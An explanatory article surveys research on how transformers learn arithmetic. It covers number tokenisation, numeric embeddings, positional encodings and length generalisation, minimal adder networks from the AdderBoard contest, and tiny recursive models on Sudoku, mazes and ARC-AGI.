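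Later models show traces of the same problem. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and writing only the answer. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes, was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that no shorter group was left over. When models misaligned the two numbers, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted one of them by three places and the Gemini models by one place, which is the length of one token in each case. However, the models with single-digit tokens made more alignment errors overall, so shorter tokens are not always better.

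### Reading whole numbers and writing them

A tokeniser splits both the question and the answer into tokens. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the two separately. They trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with either digits or whole numbers as input tokens and either digits or whole numbers as output tokens. The networks that output digits wrote the units first, so no digit depended on one written later.

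| Input tokens | Output tokens | Exact answers (average of the best five checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

The researchers conclude that the output tokens drive the effect. A network that writes 578 as one token has to choose among 1,000 answers at once, and the training signal does not show which digit was wrong. A network that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately makes three choices among ten and receives a correction for each. Networks with the same output tokens did train in similar ways across all the runs, but the accuracies in the table fit the conclusion less well. Both networks that used whole numbers on one side and digits on the other came close to 99%, and only the network with whole numbers for both input and output did much worse.

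Their measurements inside the networks support the conclusion more clearly. At the equals sign, a classifier could read all three digits of the answer from the networks that wrote it as a whole number, but only the units digit from the networks that wrote it one digit at a time, which did not need to work out the other digits that early.

This becomes a disadvantage when a model writes the most significant digit first, as language models normally do. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on a carry from the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined Gemma and Mistral, which write each digit as a separate token, as they produced the hundreds digit. A classifier recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time and the tens digit notably more often, which suggests that these models look only one column ahead. In Llama 3,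 which writes the three digits as one token, the classifier recovered all three well.

### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Some language models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of such errors, Ni (2026) attributes this mistake to the tokeniser. With tokens of up to three digits, the numbers become "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and the token for 11 stands for a larger number than the token for 9. Single-digit tokens avoid this problem because the first digits after the point are 1 and 9. Ordinary text may also contribute to the error, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9.

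Systematic tests of models from 2025 found such errors to be rare, although the survey describes them as frequent. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) asked eight large models to pick the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, many with the same leading digits. The models were right in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and on how long it reasoned. GPT-5, which uses three-digit tokens, scored at least 98.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses single-digit tokens, scored 100%. Large models can therefore learn to compare numbers correctly with either kind of token.

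When it reasoned at length, GPT-5 gave the exact answer to 98.4% of additions and subtractions of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, using an average of 3,779 tokens per problem. With minimal reasoning, it used 21 tokens and got 76.6% right. Kreitner and colleagues take this as a reason to represent each number by one well-chosen vector.

### Vectors designed for numbers

The simplest such encoding is xVal, which multiplies one trainable vector by the value of the number. Similar numbers get similar vectors, and no number needs a symbol the network hasn't seen. However, a transformer's normalisation layers rescale its vectors and would erase large differences in size, so xVal has to scale all numbers to between −5 and 5. If the largest number is a billion, 1 and 2 become 0.000000005 and 0.00000001, which the network can hardly distinguish. Kreitner and colleagues tried a logarithmic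 scale, but xVal still performed poorly on all their tasks.

*FoNE* (Zhou et al., 2026) builds the circles in from the start. Its encoding, Fourier Number Embedding, uses two entries for each digit. The first two place the number on a circle of period 10, the next two on a circle of period 100, and so on. The number 18 sits at 288 degrees on the first circle and 64.8 degrees on the second, and 25 sits at 180 and 90 degrees. Adding the angles gives 108 and 154.8 degrees, which are the positions of 43. The carry needs no separate step because the second circle encodes all of 18, not only its tens digit.

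On six-digit addition, a network with these vectors reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 as much data as networks with ordinary tokens. A transformer with 38 million weights, trained from scratch, also beat a pretrained Llama model of about a billion weights that had been fine-tuned on the tasks. The vectors save this much data because they build in a correct symmetry, in which adding k rotates every number's vector in the same way.

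Multiplication does not correspond to any simple rotation. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network multiplying numbers in this form must in effect convert them to digits, multiply the digits and convert the result back. In their experiments, networks using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Zhou et al. report perfect scores on multiplication, and the results may disagree because the two papers used different numbers. Kreitner and colleagues used decimals spread over 29 orders of magnitude and trained one network on several tasks at once.

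The BitTokens encoding gives each number the 64 bits that computers use for decimals, with one for the sign, 11 for the size and 52 for the digits. Each bit fills one entry of the vector, and a second set of bits represents the number's reciprocal, which helps with division. The network predicts each bit of its answer separately. In a transformer with 117 million weights, trained on 30 million examples per task, BitTokens was nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division, and did better than xVal, FoNE and ordinary tokens. Among the ordinary tokens, single digits consistently did better than longer chunks.

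BitTokens also has drawbacks. Its training loss does not reflect how close an answer is. If the answer is 7 (0111 in binary), the loss is higher for predicting 8 (1000), which has four wrong bits, than for 3 (0011), which has one. The network also has to finish the whole calculation before it outputs anything. When averaging several numbers, ordinary tokens did better than all the one-token encodings, probably because the network could work out the answer one piece at a time. Kreitner and colleagues tested only small networks. According to Ni's survey, changes to tokens and position signals that help a model trained from scratch often cannot be added to a large model after pretraining.

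### The choice of base

Different number bases make different properties of a number easy to read. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. A classifier could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from the number vectors in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, it did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15 are products of smaller numbers with no common factor greater than 1, while 16 is not. In base 10, for example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so a network can add modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately. This result describes the vectors, not how many examples each base needs.

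In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 transformers on the same arithmetic task, one for each number base from 2 to 57. The task is to take an odd number n, replace it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halve it until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, the sequence is 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the answer is 13. Each transformer was trained on about 300 million examples, with numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

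The number of steps depends on how n ends in binary. The final digit in base 32 gives the last five binary digits, and in base 24 it gives the last three. In an odd base, every digit affects whether n is odd or even, so a network has to combine them all just to find the last binary digit. Base 2 shows the ending most directly, but networks using it reached only 95% to 99% accuracy, perhaps because a number near a trillion has 40 digits in base 2 and only 8 in base 32.

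All the models learned the binary endings in the same order in every base, and a poor base mainly slowed them down. After 300 million examples, the base-11 model could handle only numbers ending in 001 or 1011 in binary, which make up 37.5% of odd numbers. In more than 90% of the errors across the study, the model had done the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong number of steps.

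## Why do transformers need help to line up the digits?

Dawes and colleagues' recurrent network read matching digits one after the other, so it didn't have to find them. A transformer usually receives a sum as one line of symbols, such as "123+456=", and has to work out which digits belong together. It then writes the answer one symbol at a time.

In this line the units digits, 3 and 6, are four places apart. In "1234+5678=" they are five places apart, and with 20-digit numbers they are 21 places apart. A network that has learned to combine each digit with the one four places before it will add three-digit numbers correctly but make mistakes at any other length.

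Writing the answer from left to right causes another difficulty. As we saw with 499 + 500 = 999 and 499 + 501 = 1,000, the first digit of an answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, so the network must work out all the carries before it writes anything. On paper we work them out one column at a time, but a transformer must do it in a fixed number of layers, however long the sum is.

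### Writing the units first

Reversing the digits makes the carries easier, because the network then writes the units digit first. For example, 123+456=579 becomes 321+654=975. Each later digit then depends on only five symbols: the two digits in its own column, the two digits in the previous column, and the answer digit that the network has just written for that previous column. If the previous column contains 3 and 8, it always produces a carry. If it contains 2 and 7, it produces a carry only if it received one, in which case its answer digit is 0 instead of 9.

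Reversing the digits doesn't help the network line them up. To write the units digit after the equals sign, it needs the digits 3 and 7 places back for three-digit numbers, but 4 and 9 places back for four-digit numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on these sums struggled with longer ones.

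Reversal also doesn't make a network learn the digits in the order we calculate them. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10.6 million weights to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, whichever digit they had to write first. They also learned faster with ordinary output than with reversed output.

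The researchers attribute this to correlations in the training data. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely. By contrast, one number's units digit gives no information about the answer's units digit, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. Once the answer's thousands digit is known, its hundreds digit becomes partly predictable. For example, if the thousands digit is 0 and one of the numbers begins with 9, the answer's hundreds digit must be 9.

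To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, with error rates near the 90% expected from guessing. The same happened when the answers were correct but the training loss ignored the thousands digit. The experiment shows that a format can simplify the calculation without making the network learn its steps in order, but it used only short sums, so it does not show what reversal does for longer ones.

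### Labels for place value

Other remedies mark each digit's place value, so that the network doesn't have to count symbols.

*Index hints* put a letter before each digit, using the same letter for the same place in each number, as in "a3b2c1+a6b5c4=a9b7c5". After writing "b", the network finds the earlier b's and uses the digits that follow them. This doesn't depend on how far apart the symbols are, so the same method works at any length.

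*Abacus embeddings* do this without extra symbols by adding to each digit a vector that marks its place within its number. *Coupled positions* give the same position number to digits with the same place value. The table shows the difference for 321+654=975.

| Symbol | 3 | 2 | 1 | + | 6 | 5 | 4 | = | 9 | 7 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
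| Place within the number | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With place labels, the rule "combine the digits that have my label" is correct for numbers of any length. But the labels bring back the problem of unseen symbols. If the training numbers have at most 20 digits, the model never trains its label for the 21st place, just as it never trained its weights for Y and Z. One solution is to start the count at a random number in each training example, so the higher labels also occur.

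*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) surveys the results of these methods. Transformers with hand-made labels reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Coupled positions gave about 95% on arithmetic at five times the training length. Index hints gave nearly 100% on copying, reversing and sorting at twice the training length, but 0% by four times the training length. A transformer without labels, writing out its intermediate steps, learned seven-digit addition fully but got no eight-digit sums right.

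Lee objects that these labels are made by hand for one task and that accuracy collapses when the pattern changes. A person has found the symmetry and arranged the input to suit it, as with Mitchell and Bowers' tables of words. Lee's method leaves more of this to training. The network keeps a probability distribution over position numbers and learns when to move it forward, move it back or reset it. After training on ten-digit sums with written-out steps, it could add numbers of more than 30 digits without hints.

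A *looped transformer* overcomes the limit of a fixed number of layers by repeating the same layers more times for longer inputs. According to Lee, such a network added binary numbers perfectly without labels or written-out steps. However, the researchers had to supply the exact number of repetitions, and accuracy dropped to zero with more or fewer. Each repetition shifts the input towards the places where the answer belongs, so stopping at the wrong moment leaves the digits in the wrong places.

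### Absolute and relative positions

Ordinary transformers represent position in different ways, which affects how they handle inputs longer than those in training. *Absolute* encodings give each position its own vector. If the network learns these vectors from inputs of at most 16 symbols, the training data never affect the vector for position 17. *Relative* encodings depend only on the distance between two symbols.

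In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) compared absolute and relative positions on a task in which the network copies the symbol a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of 8 to 16 symbols and tested them on up to 48. With learned absolute positions, accuracy was 100% within the training range and about 7% beyond it, where guessing would give 5%. With a relative method called *rotary encoding*, accuracy was still 83% at 48 symbols when the network had to copy the symbol just before the last one.

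Rotary encoding turns each position's vectors by angles proportional to the position. Attention compares a vector q at position n with a vector k at position t by a dot product, and

(R_n q) · (R_t k) = q · (R_(t−n) k)

where R_n is the rotation for position n. The result depends on t − n, so shifting both positions by the same amount changes nothing. This is an exact symmetry of the architecture, and a preference for one distance that the network learns on short inputs applies unchanged to long ones.

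Accuracy still falls with length because attention weights must add up to 1, and every extra symbol gets a small share of the weight. Singh and colleagues model the weight on the correct symbol as 1/(α + c(L − 1)), where L is the length. For a symbol three places back, their fitted values are α = 1.00 and c = 0.0096, so the weight falls from about 0.87 at 16 symbols to 0.69 at 48.

Addition is harder than this task because the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers. With a relative encoding, the network would keep using the distance it learned from short sums, which is wrong for longer ones.

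### Padding, shifting and a theorem

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, padded every number on the left with blanks to one fixed length, so that matching digits were always the same distance apart. Their six-layer transformers output all the digits of the answer at once and were trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with at most five digits.

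Accuracy dropped sharply at six digits when the networks used absolute positions. With relative positions, they could add numbers of up to 50 digits, although accuracy declined with length and fell abruptly at 50, where no blanks remained between the plus sign and the second number. The networks had apparently come to rely on the blanks. They were trained only on short sums, but the researchers used a small set of longer sums to choose which stage of training to report, so the results are more favourable than if they had chosen using short sums alone.

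Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether data augmentation could teach the same symmetry. They added zeros to the right of both numbers, turning 12 + 34 into 12,000 + 34,000, and trained a network with absolute positions on all the shifted versions. It got 99.7% of new shifted sums right, but only 81% of random ten-digit sums. The network was least accurate on the units digit, at 90%. In training, nonzero digits in the highest places had always come with zeros in the units column, and the network had learned to depend on that.

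They then proved a theorem about a simpler task and a simpler network. The input is a row of vectors x_1 to x_n, and the correct output at position i combines the vector there with its two neighbours:

y_i = α(θ·x_i) + β(θ·x_(i−1)) + β(θ·x_(i+1))

where θ is a fixed vector and α and β are fixed numbers. In training, only the first n_1 positions contain data, and the others contain zeros. In testing, all the positions contain data. The network has one attention layer without the usual normalisation, and it trains by gradient descent with unlimited data and a tiny penalty on large weights. With absolute positions, its output has the form

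ŷ_i = Σ_r (v·x_r)(p_r·p_i)

where p_r is the vector for position r and v is a vector of weights. The correct solution has v = θ, p_i·p_i = α, p_i·p_(i±1) = β and all other products equal to 0.

- With learned absolute positions, the position vectors outside the first n_1 positions shrink to about zero, and the network fails there. The zeros in the input mean that training provides no evidence about how those positions should contribute, and the penalty on large weights removes whatever was there.
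- With absolute positions and shifted copies of the data, the products between different positions end up large even when β = 0 and they should all be zero. Positions that are far apart never contain data at the same time, so nothing in training corrects their product.
- With relative positions, the network has one number for each distance. Training sets it to α for distance 0, β for distance 1 in either direction, and about 0 for the rest. The network then works at every position.

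In the relative version, the network shares weights by using one number wherever the same distance occurs, so evidence from the first n_1 positions applies to all of those places.

Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that a network needs the structure in its positional encoding to generalise beyond the training lengths. But the theorem shows only that two specific alternatives fail in a one-layer linear network on a task without carries. It doesn't cover other encodings, other kinds of training data or deeper networks.

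The position encoding also has to match the task. To multiply a long number by a three-digit number, a network has to combine each digit of the short number with every digit of the long one, however far apart they are. Networks that used relative positions did not generalize to longer numbers. When the researchers gave each digit of the short number one fixed position vector for all its links, and used relative positions elsewhere, a network trained on numbers of up to five digits retained 90% of its accuracy at 16 digits.

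Later theory helps explain why the padding mattered. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves when a single attention head that uses only relative positions generalizes exactly to longer inputs. The distance the head needs to attend across must settle on a single value almost everywhere, and the position encoding must be able to score that distance above all others. Padded addition has such a distance between matching digits, but ordinary addition does not seem to. The paper also describes a task in which a network fails at longer lengths when it matches positions but succeeds when it matches content. Index hints make content matching possible for addition.

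### Doing without a position signal

A transformer that predicts the next symbol can partly recover the order of the symbols without any positional encoding. Each position receives information only from earlier ones, so later positions have more symbols to draw on. Lee's survey cites a 2023 study in which transformers without positional encoding did better on longer inputs than those with the usual encodings, though their ability to handle longer inputs was still very limited.

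*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separated the effect of distance from the effect of length. Its eight-layer networks always received 256 symbols and had to copy ten of them after a delay. Training used delays of 15 to 25 symbols, and the test used other delays. Networks without positional encoding did best in most cases, and those with rotary encoding did worst.

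This result seems to contradict Singh and colleagues' because the tasks make different demands. Their task always needed the same distance, which rotary encoding preserves. In delayed copying the distance varies from case to case, and a network biased towards the distances in its training data makes mistakes on others. Unpadded addition is more like delayed copying in this respect, but Nevermann and Gros did not test addition, and they write that the mechanisms behind their results still need explaining.

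*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) goes further, claiming that models must omit positional encodings to generalise to longer inputs on algorithmic tasks. It argues that a model that encodes absolute positions cannot handle positions it has never seen. That is a good argument against learned absolute positions, but the results with relative positions show that the claim is too broad. Sorting is also an unusually favourable case for leaving out positions, because the order of the input does not affect the answer.

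### Long examples of related tasks

Cai and colleagues changed the training data rather than the architecture. They trained a transformer on reversed addition of up to 16 digits together with two easier tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each column without carrying, and the other was to mark the columns where a carry occurs. The network could then often add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training with reversed subtraction of up to 32 digits had a similar effect.

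Addition did not extend to longer numbers when the extra task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. This is probably because copying one number doesn't require matching digits between two, while the easier tasks require the same alignment as addition. The researchers also found some evidence that the networks reused the same attention heads for addition and its related tasks.

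The method worked best when the longest numbers in the two kinds of task differed by no more than a factor of two. It was unreliable, with clear differences among five random starts on the same data. It also needs long examples of some task, so it achieves less than a child who goes from short sums to long ones. In Nevermann and Gros's experiments, a second copying task sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and with rotary encoding it mostly hurt.

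Ordinary text may provide similar practice. Cai and colleagues took versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, from different stages of pretraining and trained each on reversed addition. Versions with more pretraining generalized better to longer sums, although they could add almost no reversed numbers before the addition training.

### How large models go wrong

The tests by Bie and colleagues described in the previous section used 100 random sums at each length. Accuracy fell with length for every model that could not run code, and most of them made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could write and run short programs. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

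Most of the errors come from the two difficulties in the "123+456=" example. A model either shifts one number relative to the other or makes what the researchers call a *close carry* error, carrying when a column's total is 9 or failing to carry when it is 10. For example, a model that starts the answer to 11 + 19 with 2 instead of 3 has missed the carry from the units column, where the total is 10.

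| Model | Errors that fit misalignment or a close carry | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

Carries are hard to get right when the digits' total is near 10, because a model that writes from left to right must judge each carry in advance, and a rough estimate of the total isn't enough to tell whether it reaches 10.

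About one column in five is a close carry, with a total of 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each close carry wrong with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. Sums of 75 digits typically have 15 close carries, so with a 5% error rate on each, only 46% of the sums would be right. The researchers counted how many close carries a model got right before its first mistake. The results often matched this prediction, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, but several other models made fewer mistakes on the last close carry than predicted.

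Such a steady error rate suggests that the model makes occasional mistakes in applying the rule, whereas misalignment suggests that it is not representing place value correctly, since a single shift makes most of the digits wrong. Bie and colleagues conclude that current architectures, data and training are not enough for reliable addition. The architecture itself is probably sufficient, however, because far smaller transformers can add ten-digit numbers without error.

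### The smallest transformer that adds

In early 2026, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's had 6,080 weights and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the problem as a contest called AdderBoard. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and it is also tested on ten more cases, which include the longest possible carries. The network must use attention and write the answer one digit at a time. Each distinct weight counts once, however many times the network uses it, and fixed wave-like position codes don't count.

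The contest lists trained networks separately from those whose weights people worked out by hand. A hand-set network shows that a transformer can represent addition, but only a trained one shows that a general training method can learn it.

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 weights that got all 10,010 test sums right. As of April 2026, the listing did not include it. The newest result is in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), which reports that an AI research agent designed a five-weight network in eight minutes that also passed all 10,010 tests.

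| Network | Method | Distinct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the April 2026 listing | Training | 62 |
| Zarechnev, March 2026 | Training | 57 |
| Smallest in the April 2026 listing | Set by hand | 10 |
| Ganesan, October 2026 | Designed by an AI agent | 5 |

In March, Zarechnev compared a trained network's 57 weights with the 36 to 40 in the hand-set networks he knew of, and estimated that the trained network had about 1.4 times as many. With 10 hand-set weights the ratio is nearly 6, and with five it is more than 11. So the gap between what a transformer can represent and what training has found is much wider than it first seemed.

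The exact counts depend on whether fixed numbers are included. In a later session, Ganesan's agent reported a network with one weight after turning the other four into constants in the program, but a stricter count gave five. Zarechnev's count of 57 also leaves out ten fixed numbers, four that describe the position codes and six that are zeros.

Liu suggests in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that much of the difficulty comes from the transformer itself. He estimates that a recurrent network might need fewer than ten weights, with one unit for the current digit and one for the carry. He replaced attention with short convolutions that cover three neighbouring columns, and trained a network with 181 weights. It learned to weight successive columns roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, much as place value does.

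According to Liu, ideal weights of this kind would give 99.5% accuracy, because three columns are enough to determine almost every carry. That figure seems to apply to single digits. A digit is wrong when the two columns before it both add up to 9 and there is a carry from an earlier column, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one such error in a ten-digit sum is close to 4%.

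### Tied weights and long carries

Zarechnev's network shows how far weight sharing can go. It started from a design with 242 weights, and he removed the rest in twelve steps, often after noticing that training had made two parts of the network nearly alike or left a part unused. The digits come in reversed order. The main savings are these:

- The ten digits lie at equal steps along an arc of a circle. Three numbers (the radius, the starting angle and the step) replace a table of 20.
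- The same ten position codes serve for both numbers and the answer, so the units digits all have the same code. This is the idea behind Abacus embeddings, and because the codes are fixed, it costs no weights.
- Attention compares positions using one matrix for both sides of the comparison, plus a single angle. Without the angle, each position would attend to another exactly as strongly as the other attends to it, and the network could not tell the direction of a carry.
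- One table of ten weights does three jobs. It prepares the digits for attention, it turns the final result into an answer, and it forms the last step of the network's small fully connected layer.

The last kind of sharing does not follow a symmetry of addition. When Zarechnev trained two of these tables separately, they came out different, yet tying them worked. Sharing one set of normalisation weights worked when the network used vectors of five numbers but failed with six. He concludes that every assumption has to be retested at each size, so there is no general rule here for which weights to tie.

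Training mattered as much as design. The networks first got many individual digits right but almost no whole sums, then improved suddenly, as in grokking. With 75 weights, only about one in ten random starts led to this improvement.

Long carries are a likely cause of the trouble. For a carry from the units column to pass through all nine other columns, the digits in each of those columns must add up to 9. This happens in about one in two billion random pairs, so random training sums almost never include such a carry. Zarechnev therefore raised the setting for the share of carry-heavy sums from 0.3 to 0.8 and reduced it later in training. With this change, a network with 74 weights succeeded from all three random starts that he tried.

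Three successes in three runs is good evidence of an improvement, because if the true success rate were still 10%, all three would succeed only one time in a thousand. But a success rate of 50% would produce the same result one time in eight, so it does not show that training now always works. Zarechnev also changed the schedule along with the share. Previously, the program removed the carry-heavy sums whenever accuracy became high, which made accuracy fall, and then brought them back. The new version phased them out at fixed steps. The improvement came from the two changes together, and their separate effects are unknown.

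Sabbaghi and colleagues had found a similar benefit for longer sums. Accuracy fell when a carry had to cascade through many columns that add up to 9, but hardly at all when many columns in a row each produced a carry, where the network needs to look back only one column. Training on five-digit sums with more long cascades improved accuracy on 40-digit sums. An even mixture of ordinary sums and sums chosen for their cascades worked better at most cascade lengths than either kind alone.

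The AdderBoard networks, by contrast, add numbers of one fixed length, which is all the contest rules require, so their success doesn't show whether they could add longer ones. Ganesan's five-weight network uses a position code that repeats every 11 symbols, presumably so that matching digits, which are ten digits and a separator apart, get the same code. For 12-digit numbers the code would have to repeat every 13 symbols. Zarechnev's network has codes for ten places and a special one for the last digit of the answer, and it has never trained on an eleventh column of input.

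## Does reusing one small network many times help beyond arithmetic?

A recurrent adder applies the same weights to every column of a sum. A network can also share weights over *depth* by feeding its output back in as input, so that the same few layers repeatedly improve a draft answer. The looped transformers in the previous section do this for addition. Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea to logic puzzles, using networks with only a few million weights.

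Sudoku shows why reusing one small network might help beyond arithmetic. The player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Filling one cell often determines another, so the player applies the same rules in many rounds, and hard puzzles take more rounds than easy ones. A network with separate weights for each round would have to learn the rules again for every round, just as an adder with separate weights for each column has to learn each column's table.

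### The loop of the Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps three vectors for each cell of the grid: x for the puzzle, y for the current draft answer and z for working memory.

1. The network takes x, y and z and returns a new z. It does this six times in a row.
2. The same network takes only y and z and returns a new y, the revised draft.
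3. Steps 1 and 2 run three times in all, so the network has now run 21 times.
4. The program reads an answer from y, compares it with the correct solution and adjusts the weights.
5. The loop starts again from the current y and z, up to 16 times.

One network can do both jobs because x is present in step 1 and absent in step 2. The network has only two layers, but it runs 21 times in each of 16 passes, for a total of 672 layers of computation. In step 4, the gradient flows only through the last seven runs, which saves memory, and the earlier runs only improve the draft.

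During training, an extra output estimates whether the draft is already correct, and the program moves on to another puzzle once it is. A single puzzle therefore gives the shared weights practice on several drafts. In testing, the model always makes all 16 passes.

### Simplifying the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

TRM is a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues published in June 2025. HRM has a fast network and a slow network, each with four layers, and its designers justified this structure by analogy with the brain. It sends the gradient back through only the last two of six network runs. This shortcut relies on a theorem that applies once further runs no longer change the state, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's state is still changing when the shortcut is used. TRM uses a single network and drops both the theorem and the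 analogy.

Both models were trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, and tested on about 423,000 others. HRM solved 55.0% of them and TRM 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part of TRM at a time.

| Version of TRM | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for memory and draft | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
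| Four layers and three memory updates, not two and six | 79.5% |
| Attention in place of a layer made for a fixed grid | 74.7% |
| Two rounds of two memory updates, not three of six | 73.7% |
| Draft and memory merged into one state | 71.9% |
| Gradient through only the last two runs | 56.5% |

The gradient accounts for the largest difference. The four-layer version does slightly more computation than the full model (48 layers per pass instead of 42) and has twice as many weights, but it solves fewer puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks with many repeats overfit less when data are scarce, but offers no theory of why repetition helps so much.

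Some of these differences may be smaller than they look, because the table's figures are from single runs. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, trained TRM from three random starts with the official code and got an average of 83.6%, which is closer to the 82.4% for separate networks than to 87.4%. Qasim and Zhang (2025), in *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion*, got 86.65% in their own rerun. Starting with few repeats and adding more during training made their training 2.26 times as fast but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

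Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared one shared network with two separate ones of the same total size in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. The shared network did better on mazes and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colour puzzles described below, but slightly worse on Sudoku. Sharing one network therefore seems to make little difference.

Repetition matters much more. In the same study, a network without it solved 18.3% of the Sudokus, while the recursive models solved between 50% and 98%. Baek and colleagues found that simply looping a transformer gave 61.7%. TRM's two-level loop, with a correction after every pass, raised this to 83.6%.

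### Sharing over positions is a separate choice

Attention shares weights across positions, but the fixed-grid layer in the full model has separate weights for every pair of cells. It still scored almost 13 points higher than attention on Sudoku. Each Sudoku cell always belongs to the same row, column and box, so what the network learns about one pair of cells doesn't always apply to other pairs the same distance apart. For example, the first and second cells of a row share a box, but the third and fourth do not.

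The layer is much worse on larger grids. On Maze-Hard, where the task is to mark the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, it solved none of the 1,000 test mazes, while the attention version solved 85.3%.

The other test was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet started in 2019 to measure how well a system finds new rules. Each puzzle has two or three pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow". The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder than ARC-AGI-1.

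| Test | Network of 27 million weights, no repeats | HRM, 27 million weights | TRM with attention, 7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

With the fixed-grid layer, TRM scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Where the symmetry comes from

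The researchers knew the puzzles' symmetries and used them to make more training data, so the models did not discover these symmetries from 1,000 examples. For Sudoku, the researchers reshuffled each puzzle in 1,000 ways that still obey the rules. For ARC-AGI, they made 1,000 versions of each puzzle by exchanging colours and by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. For mazes, they used only the eight rotations and reflections of a square.

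Even 1,000 copies cover less than a billionth of a typical Sudoku's orbit. We can relabel the digits in 9! = 362,880 ways. We can also reorder the rows within each band of three, reorder the bands, do the same for columns, and swap rows with columns, which makes 6^8 × 2 = 3,359,232 arrangements. Together, these changes give about 1.2 trillion versions of the puzzle. A network trained on 1,000 of them still has to generalise, but the copies give it examples of differences that do not matter.

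On ARC-AGI, HRM and TRM also depend on a label for each puzzle. They train on each demonstration pair as a separate example, including pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the answers to the test grids. They never receive a puzzle's demonstration grids and test grid together. Each puzzle has an identifier with its own trainable vector, and only this vector indicates which rule to apply to the test grid.

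Every transformed copy of a puzzle also has its own vector of 512 trained numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, that is up to about 490 million numbers, which the usual figure of seven million weights does not include.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined one released TRM on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The model normally answers 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle, and the program then undoes the transformations and takes the most common answer.

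| Condition | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 transformed copies | 40.00% |
| One answer to the original puzzle | 29.25% |
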